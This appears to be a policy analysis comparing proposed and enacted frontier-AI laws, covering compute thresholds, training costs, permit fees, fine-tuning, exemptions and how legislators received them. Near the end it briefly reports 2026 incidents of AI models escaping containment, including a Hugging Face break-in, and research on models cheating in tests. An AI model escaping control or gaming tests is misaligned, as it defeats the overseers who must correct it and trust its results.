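Renting an H100 chip cost roughly $3 an hour in 2024. If the chips run at half speed, as the MIRI researchers assume, 10^24 FLOP takes about 560,000 chip-hours, or $1.7 million. If computation per dollar grew by a factor of 1.3 each year, the price of that computation halved between April 2024 and December 2026, though a chip shortage could have kept prices higher. The estimates below cover one successful run and exclude salaries, data and failed experiments.

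| Training compute | Rule that starts there | Cost in April 2024 | Cost in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval under MIRI's draft agreement | $17,000 | $8,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Medium-concern tier of the 2024 CAIP bill | $1.7 million | $830,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | ControlAI's training licence; Aguirre's registration | $17 million | $8.3 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's S.B. 53; the FRONTIER Act | $170 million | $83 million |
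| 10^27 FLOP | Aguirre's cap | $1.7 billion | $830 million |

Few university departments would reach 10^24 FLOP. One with a hundred H100s would need all of them for about 230 days. Larger research institutes have already reached it. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, published OLMo 2 32B in March 2025. The model has 32 billion weights and was trained on about six trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A start-up that had raised $5 million could also pay for such a run at the end of 2026 and have over $4 million left.

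The medium tier would cost these developers little. If registration and three months of tests took $20,000 of staff time, that would add about 2 per cent to the cost of the run. The larger expense comes if the model scores 80 per cent on a listed benchmark, because the developer must then stop and apply for permits.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report a common criticism that the compute threshold in California's S.B. 1047 would cover far more than frontier models as computing got cheaper. Falling prices alone would take a long time to have this effect on the CAIP bill. If its threshold stayed at 10^24, a run of that size would still cost about $120,000 in 2034. But better algorithms give the agency a reason to keep lowering the threshold. If it cut the threshold to a third each year, a run at the threshold would cost about $28,000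 by April 2027, an amount many graduate students could get a grant for. The objection therefore applies much more to the updates that would keep the threshold useful than to the number in the bill.

The FRONTIER Act appears to favour small developers. *Congress moves at tech pace* recommends that the bill's sponsors let officials lower the compute threshold "rather than" raise it, which implies that the bill allows only increases. If so, small firms would gain some certainty, but the law would miss a growing number of efficiently trained models.

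### Fees and tracking

The CAIP bill doesn't set the application fee. Mowshowitz thought any fee large enough to matter would be outrageous. But Chilson wrote that fines and fees would fund the agency, in which case they would have to cover the judges. Eighty judges at $300,000 each, including support staff, would cost $24 million a year. Divided among 160 applications, that is $150,000 each, or $600,000 for a model that needs all four permits.

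The fees would be small for Marram, the imaginary company with a 10^26 FLOP model, compared with its training cost of $83 million. A start-up whose 10^24 FLOP model had become high-concern would pay almost as much in fees as it had spent on training. Fee relief would therefore help small developers, but the bill grants it by type of project rather than size of developer. Meta could apply for free if its model was open source, while a five-person company with a closed model would have to hope for the unspecified support for small business. If half of the applications were free, the others would cost $300,000 each.

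Waiving fees also leaves the main burden in place. Chilson complained that open-source projects would have to track all their users and ensure each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called this false, replying that such projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly. Neither point resolves the complaint, because a professor who publishes a high-concern model would save $600,000 but still have no practical way to check who downloads it.

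### A small firm that adapts a large model

A twelve-person company might want to fine-tune Marram's model to spot fraudulent insurance claims. If the model has a trillion weights and the company uses ten million tokens of old claims, fine-tuning takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, or roughly $50 of computing.

Under the CAIP bill, the company would probably still need separate permits to train the model, hold the new weights and deploy it, because Marram's model is high-concern and a fine-tuned copy is a different set of weights. Fraud detection is on the fast-track list, so each application could be under two pages. The list has nothing similar to advising tenants in disputes with landlords, so if the company adapted the same model for that, it might have to file three full applications for another $50 job, unless the agency treated the listed uses as examples and added its own.

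The fraud detector is no safer than the tenants' adviser, because fine-tuning on insurance claims doesn't remove what a model already knows. An employee with access to the weights could ask the fraud detector to find a security vulnerability in a hospital's software. Mowshowitz objected to the list for this reason, and suggested an easy waiver for anyone whose work "cannot create any new dangers". But he also thought a company fine-tuning a model for its recommendation engine shouldn't have to deal with the agency at all.

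Who holds the weights matters more here than how the model is used. If Marram did the fine-tuning on its own computers and let the insurance company send questions, Marram's safeguards and monitoring would still apply, and even two pages would be more than necessary. If the insurance company took a copy of the weights, the agency should examine that company's security, whatever it planned to do with the model. The drafters could replace the list of uses with this distinction and lose little.

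ControlAI's rule handles the fraud detector better because it depends on whether the model's capabilities rose rather than on the customer's purpose. The company would get its application licence automatically. The rule is weak against a series of small changes, however. If each of ten successive versions were 3 per cent better at some dangerous task, and the regulator compared each one only with the version before, it might approve them all automatically, even though the tenth would be 34 per cent better than the model it had licensed. The regulator should always compare new versions with that original model.

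Under Aguirre's tiers, a detector the company built from scratch would be in RT-0, or in RT-1 if it matched human experts. A detector built on a general, expert model would probably be in RT-2, unless the company could show that its version had become narrow. RT-2 would require registration, a safety case and an independent audit, and almost any audit would cost more than $50.

Congress's FRONTIER Act similarly leaves unclear how much fine-tuning would make a company a frontier developer. Companies that only use other firms' AI tools would have the lightest requirements, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). But anyone who has trained a frontier model is a frontier developer, whatever the company's size, and the compute total for such a model includes "any subsequent substantial modification", in the words of the Office of Rep. Trahan. A $50 fine-tuning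 job is surely not substantial, but a $5 million one might be, and the basic duties have no minimum company size. S.B. 1047 avoided the problem by setting numerical thresholds for how much fine-tuning created a new covered model.

The grandfather clause would help small firms as well as large developers, since a clinic that had built its records system on an existing model could presumably go on using it. But companies often update a chatbot for years under one name, so without a limit on modifications, a developer could keep training an exempt model and never apply for a permit. One solution would be to end the exemption once the additional training passed a tenth of the compute used to train the original model. For GPT-4 that would be about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which no small customer would reach by accident.

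### Exemption by capability

An early text of S.B. 1047, California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have let a developer decide before training whether a large model qualified for a "limited duty exemption" based on its capabilities. A company planning a very large but harmless model could in principle have avoided most of the bill's requirements. Legislators later removed the exemption. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, regretted the removal, arguing that it made the bill more costly without making anyone safer.

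The post is right about harmless models if developers judge them honestly. But Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that when a law's coverage depends on whether a model has dangerous properties, developers have an incentive not to investigate or disclose those properties. This problem is most acute when developers can exempt themselves. Such an exemption would be safer if developers had to publish their reasons and lost the exemption as soon as anyone, including an outside researcher, found the ability they had ruled out.

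### Universities

New York's RAISE Act explicitly exempts universities, but California's S.B. 53 does not, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's October 2025 comparison. The difference has almost no practical effect at these laws' thresholds. S.B. 53's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and a university that could spend $83 million on one training run would be very unusual.

An exemption for academics would matter much more in the safety groups' drafts. At 10^24 FLOP it seems reasonable, since it would spare research institutes a monthly requirement. Exempting them from capability triggers would be a mistake, because a university laboratory might build a small model trained on genetic data, and its danger doesn't depend on who built it. A company could also sponsor a university's training run and then use the results. The CAIP bill's narrower provision, free applications for research, avoids the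 first problem because the laboratory still has to apply.

### Exempting by the size of the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the largest companies instead of sorting models. In their sample wording, the law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the figure is only an illustration. The work must be expressly or foreseeably aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people, so a weather service or a car maker would fall outside the law without having to file any paperwork.

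They compare this with American finance, where many rules depend on an institution's size because financial products change quickly and a failure in the institution's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulation applies to individual products, which suits an industry where development is slow. They think AI is more like banking. Some of the risks they have in mind, such as a saboteur on the staff or the theft of an algorithm that would help a rival build something powerful, don't come from any one model.

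Exemptions granted model by model can also miss dangerous combinations. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with two models, a highly capable agent with no knowledge of how to make biological weapons and a much weaker model with some of that knowledge. A regulator who looked at the weaker model alone might approve it on the basis of a short form, and the developer could then connect it to the agent. A rule that covers the whole company can require the developer to assess the two models together.

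The sample rule would protect small firms almost completely, since Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten companies at the American frontier. They also expect it to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do. That is plausible for identifying the leaders, who have to keep up with one another's spending, but the rule would miss a company that cheaply reproduces their models' abilities a year or two later.

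How spending is counted would determine whether some developers are exempt. A laboratory that spent $900 million every year would never be covered by the sample rule. The FRONTIER Act adds up spending over 36 months, so the same laboratory would pass $1 billion in its second year. Companies might also split their spending among subsidiaries to stay exempt. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together, and courts and regulators already have ways to address such splitting, such as the common control tests in banking law.

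Revenue is a worse measure than spending for deciding which developers to exempt. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act used revenue alone, which would have let a well-funded laboratory with no sales train frontier models without any duties. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose new company was reportedly worth $32 billion. The bill has no revenue test for its basic duties. But the next tier requires $50 million in revenue, so a laboratory that spent $3 billion and sold nothing would apparently avoid the annual audit. The top tier, at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, covers roughly five companies.

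The Center for AI Policy moved towards this approach with the $1 billion spending exemption in its 2025 bill. The exemption addressed complaints about small developers, but it left out small, specialised models that a capability definition would catch. Training a genetic model with 10^23 FLOP would cost about $83,000 at the end of 2026, one twelve-thousandth of the exemption limit.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that company-based rules may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. They would spend heavily on making infrastructure more resilient. They also think governments might then turn to strict controls on possessing and using powerful models, despite the threat to personal liberty. Those controls would apply to the universities and small firms that the $1 billion threshold had exempted.

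## How legislators received the proposals

No legislature has enacted any of the safety groups' drafts. Only one of the groups, ControlAI, appears to have had its own text introduced in a national parliament, and that text contains neither concern tiers nor licences.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy announced its bill in April 2024 without naming a congressional sponsor. By July it was promoting a much smaller plan, explaining that an election and a short congressional calendar made major legislation difficult. *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) asked Congress for cybersecurity standards across the AI industry, emergency preparedness for current and future AI threats, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. None of the three measures needs a compute threshold or a permit.

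The group proposed permits again on 29 April 2025 in the Responsible AI Act, which bases coverage on training spending and generality instead of FLOP. As the Center for AI Policy described it, the bill covers only the largest general-purpose systems and exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and those who make narrow AI with limited applications. Covered developers would need independent auditors to confirm that their safeguards against catastrophe were adequate. A new Frontier AI Administration would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. Data centres would have to meet minimum standards for physical security, cybersecurity and customer checks.

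The announcement does not include the four concern levels. Its spending exemption serves the same purpose as the low-concern tier but covers far more developers. The medium tier seems to have been dropped, along with its training plans, monthly tests and 80 per cent rule. Of the four high-concern permits, the announcement keeps the one for deployment and replaces the hardware permit with security standards. It has no equivalent of the "extremely high-concern" level but keeps the emergency powers.

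This was a large retreat. Marram's 10^26 FLOP run, which needed four permits under the 2024 bill, would cost about $83 million at the end of 2026, so the company would need no permit if that were its only spending on training. At the same prices, $1 billion buys about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, which is more than Aguirre would let anyone use. The announcement is unclear on whether the $1 billion figure means everything a developer spends on training. If it does, the largest developers would be covered much sooner.

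Even this version went further than Congress had. The Center for AI Policy called it "relatively ambitious" by the standards of mid-2025, but also roughly the minimum needed to give humanity a reasonable chance of survival. The group invited congressional offices to use any part of it without credit, and offered three "bite-sized" policies to offices that wanted less.

Green-Lowe then appealed online for donations, explaining that the group had failed to get funding from traditional donors and would have to close within 30 days. Kraus announced in the group's newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, that the group was closing for lack of funding, although new donations might revive it and it might still support a few small projects. A former employee later wrote in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* (AIS stands for AI safety) that the group "is no more".

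The former employee blames both the group and its funders. The group hired too quickly and ended up with people in the wrong jobs and too little technical expertise. Disagreements about direction followed, and two founding members left early. Funders set a very high bar for advocacy because they feared it could backfire, for example by making AI safety a partisan issue. A former employee has an obvious interest in blaming the funders, but this one says people familiar with the funding persuaded them to give more weight to the group's own mistakes.

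The staff held 406 meetings with congressional staffers in two years, fewer than one for each of the 535 members of Congress. Green-Lowe estimated that the average staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, which would not be enough time to read the 2024 bill once.

According to the essay, congressional offices accepted the group's edits to their draft bills in three cases. The edits expanded the powers of a safety office, protected the financial independence of safety officials and gave agencies new authority. The former employee doesn't name the bills, and none of the three edits concerns tiers.

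### ControlAI in Westminster

ControlAI began approaching British parliamentarians at the end of 2024 and says it has briefed more than 150. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), an outside assessment, reports that its statement had 125 signatories from several parties by 5 May 2026. The statement recognises superintelligence as a national and global security threat and, in the words of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". An MP could sign it without wanting licences, a FLOP threshold or a ban, so the count is a better measure of concern than of support for ControlAI's policies.

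The House of Lords then held two debates in January 2026. Lord Fairfax secured the first, on 8 January, in which one peer said there were perhaps five years left to act (Parallel Parliament (2026)). In the second, on 29 January, Lord Hunt asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence, and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament). The government did not change its position. When peers asked about AI legislation in July, a minister pointed them to a "regulation for growth" bill and the work of the AI Security Institute, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

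ControlAI also worked with the Labour MP Alex Sobel on an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* explains that the amendment would let a minister order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, and that more than ten MPs supported it. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government rejected the idea of a kill switch.

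The group's main text is the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI wrote with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The bill drops the three licences in the 2025 licensing brief, along with their compute thresholds. It keeps a ban and restricts whatever might lead to what it bans.

The bill defines superintelligence by its effects, as an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This avoids the brief's problem with "human intelligence", since nobody has to compare the system with a person, but nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the army.

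The restrictions on "precursors" are meant to deal with that. The bill has three kinds:

- Resources are measurable inputs, and the Home Secretary must include compute among them. Suppliers that the Home Secretary designates would keep a register of their customers and report their capacity.
- Skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The bill lists cyberattack, human manipulation, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology, in each case without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions against improving them.
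- Accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The one the bill names is automated AI research, and pursuing it would be a crime.

The last category is much better drafted than the brief's rule against AI improving AI. It applies only when the AI helps determine the research goals or methods and no person has approved them before each important stage. A programmer could therefore ask a chatbot to fix a bug. An agent could run fifty experiments overnight if a researcher had approved them the evening before, but it would probably break the law if it picked the experiments itself, because the researcher's approval would not come until the next morning.

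The rule on skills may go further than ControlAI intended. Under section 7, deliberately trying to materially improve a listed skill counts as facilitating superintelligence, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Suppose a security firm trains an agent to break into its clients' networks so that the clients can fix the holes. The agent's ability to break in unaided is a cyberattack skill, improving it is the purpose of the work, and the bill rules out the defence that the activity was meant to be beneficial. The rule would also cover a government laboratory doing similar work, because this part of the bill binds the Crown. An exemption for authorised security testing would fix this.

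A company convicted under the main offences could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would have to order the destruction of the forfeited weights and hardware unless it needed them as evidence. ControlAI's brief had given developers no reason to report accidents, but it later added a self-reporting scheme to protect those who had taken specified precautions and then reported an accident. Some errors remain, such as a wrong subsection reference in the penalty clause for ignoring the precautions.

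Sobel presented the bill on 8 September 2026 (UK Parliament (2026), *What's on*), under a procedure that gives an MP ten minutes to argue for new legislation. He told the Commons that "no company, government or individual" knows how to keep superintelligent AI under control, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The law firm notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, because they lack parliamentary time and government support. Sobel's bill lacked government support from the start. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government didn't consider it the "right approach" but was exploring narrower action on national security risks. A week later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, and the government again declined (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers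 want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The second reading was due on 13 November, but the bill was unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq.

ControlAI (2026) is repeating the campaign in the United States, Canada and Germany. The clearest American result is Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, from the Turkish news site Mynet, reports that ControlAI advised on the bill. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) says the bill was introduced on 3 September, though Pinsent Masons, writing some days later, still expected it to be introduced.

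The American bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced development until a new cabinet-level agency had safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies that broke the ban could be dissolved, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Because of its review process, the bill is the closest proposal to the 2024 CAIP bill that a member of Congress has put forward, although developers would have to stop work before reviews began.

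### What lawmakers wrote themselves

The origins of the laws that passed are well documented and do not include the safety groups' tiers. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, he convened a working group on frontier models, and the legislature then took up S.B. 53 (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee). Newsom signed S.B. 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's governor and legislative leaders used that law as the framework for the RAISE Act, according to JD Supra.

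The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed covered developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December with amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53 (Gluck 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*).

In Congress, Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, dated 22 July 2026, would sort developers rather than models into tiers. The government would license independent verification organisations, and each developer in the top tier would have to hire one. The verifier would need access to unredacted records at any time, and would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

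Verifiers would apply a looser standard than a safety case. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model worth $10 billion to society with a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster would pass because the expected harm is only $5 billion, even though the 1 in 2,000 figure would be mostly guesswork.

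The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. According to Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer requested one, and no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. The 2024 CAIP bill let an emergency last a year. The FRONTIER Act also confirms its critics' suspicion that officials may only raise the thresholds. When they do, they must take better algorithms into account, although these are the main reason to lower a compute threshold.

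| Text | Status | Several tiers | Permission in advance | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 CAIP bill | Model bill, no sponsor at release | Four, by model | Four permits for high-concern models | Probably, at the top |
| 2025 CAIP bill | Model bill | None announced | Deployment permit | None announced |
| ControlAI licensing brief | Policy proposal | Three licences, no levels | Yes | Yes |
| ControlAI's British bill | Introduced September 2026 | No | No | Yes |
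| Sanders-Casar bill | Announced September 2026 | No | Review, after a pause | Yes |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Introduced 2025 | No | Government testing before release | No |
| California's S.B. 53 | Signed September 2025 | Two, by developer | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Two, by developer | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending since July 2026 | Three, by developer | No, but verifiers need a licence | Temporary orders only |

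If passed, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors aim that clause at laws like California's and New York's. The clause doesn't list state licences for training, so a state might still be free to create one, though no state has shown much interest in doing so.

### Why disclosure advanced and licensing did not

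California comes closest to a controlled experiment. Senator Scott Wiener sponsored both S.B. 1047 and S.B. 53, both used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the same governor decided on them a year apart. He vetoed S.B. 1047, which required developers to be able to shut their models down, and signed S.B. 53, which was built on published safety frameworks and had passed the state Senate 37 to 0 in an earlier version. S.B. 1047 never required a licence, so even a bill much weaker than the safety groups' proposals failed to become law. CSIS reaches the same conclusion about the states generally, writing that the heaviest approaches "failed to gain traction" while moderate ones became law.

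The burden on companies explains part of this. The leading companies already write safety frameworks, so a duty to publish one adds little work, whereas the four permits added 180 days to Marram's project. The Center for AI Policy took the objection seriously enough to estimate, in one of its last pieces of work, what its bill would cost the public and private sectors (Kraus).

Industry opposition is hard to separate from cost, since companies oppose expensive rules. The former CAIP employee regards the fight over S.B. 1047 as proof that AI companies will resist strong rules whatever they claim to want. The companies' own proposals also suggest this resistance. In June 2026 OpenAI suggested that Congress write the recent state laws into federal law and then bar the states from adding their own (Institute for Security and Technology). Lawmakers and a leading developer favour the same kind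 of rule, but this doesn't prove that one persuaded the other.

Competition with China is a stronger argument against licensing than against reporting requirements, because getting a permit takes time and publishing a report need not cause delay. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says policymakers are weighing catastrophic risk against the fear that burdensome rules will slow innovation or weaken American competitiveness. But the argument can't be decisive by itself. The Trump administration held back American models in 2026 while Chinese developers carried on, which suggests that officials will accept delay when they control it.

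Distrust of agencies is the explanation that best fits the FRONTIER Act. The Act's private verifiers, short orders and burden of proof on the Secretary address the complaints that Chilson and others made about the 2024 CAIP bill. This distrust does not extend to all regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

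Another explanation is that Congress passes very little legislation. Kraus lists eight bills that the Center for AI Policy endorsed and Congress did not pass. Most were modest, and they included whistleblower protection and standards for screening synthetic DNA. Since those failed too, the failure of a federal licensing regime is weak evidence about licensing itself. The California comparison is therefore better evidence than anything that happened in Washington, and it supports cost and industry opposition over the other explanations.

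### The incidents of 2026

Sanders's office said his bill was a response to the containment failures that AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026, according to MeriTalk. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the British and American bills to fears that AI systems will escape human control. Sobel called for action in July, saying, "This is an early warning shot."

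The incidents changed how legislators received the proposals more than they changed the proposals. The ban and the verification scheme both predate the disclosures. ControlAI had published its bill by May, and the Great American AI Act, a June discussion draft from Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, already proposed independent verification, according to the American Action Forum. The FRONTIER Act of 22 July also relies on independent verification. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) says the incidents and the AI Security Institute's research on models that cheat in tests fuelled calls for developers to slow down. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a new AI bill. But the British government refused to support a ban, and Pinsent Masons expected Sanders's bill to fail in a Congress with a Republican majority.

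Graduated licensing gained the least support. Alarmed legislators turned to a ban or an off switch, and the group that had written the most detailed tiers no longer existed, so it could not offer them an alternative.

The drafts would have treated the Hugging Face break-in very differently. Under the 2024 CAIP bill, OpenAI would have needed a permit before training the models, and the agency would have scored its protection against escape as part of the permit process. Under ControlAI's British bill, if the work had taken place in Britain, prosecutors could have asked whether OpenAI had set out to make its models better at attacking computers. The FRONTIER Act would probably have classed the episode as a loss of control, which a developer must report afterward.
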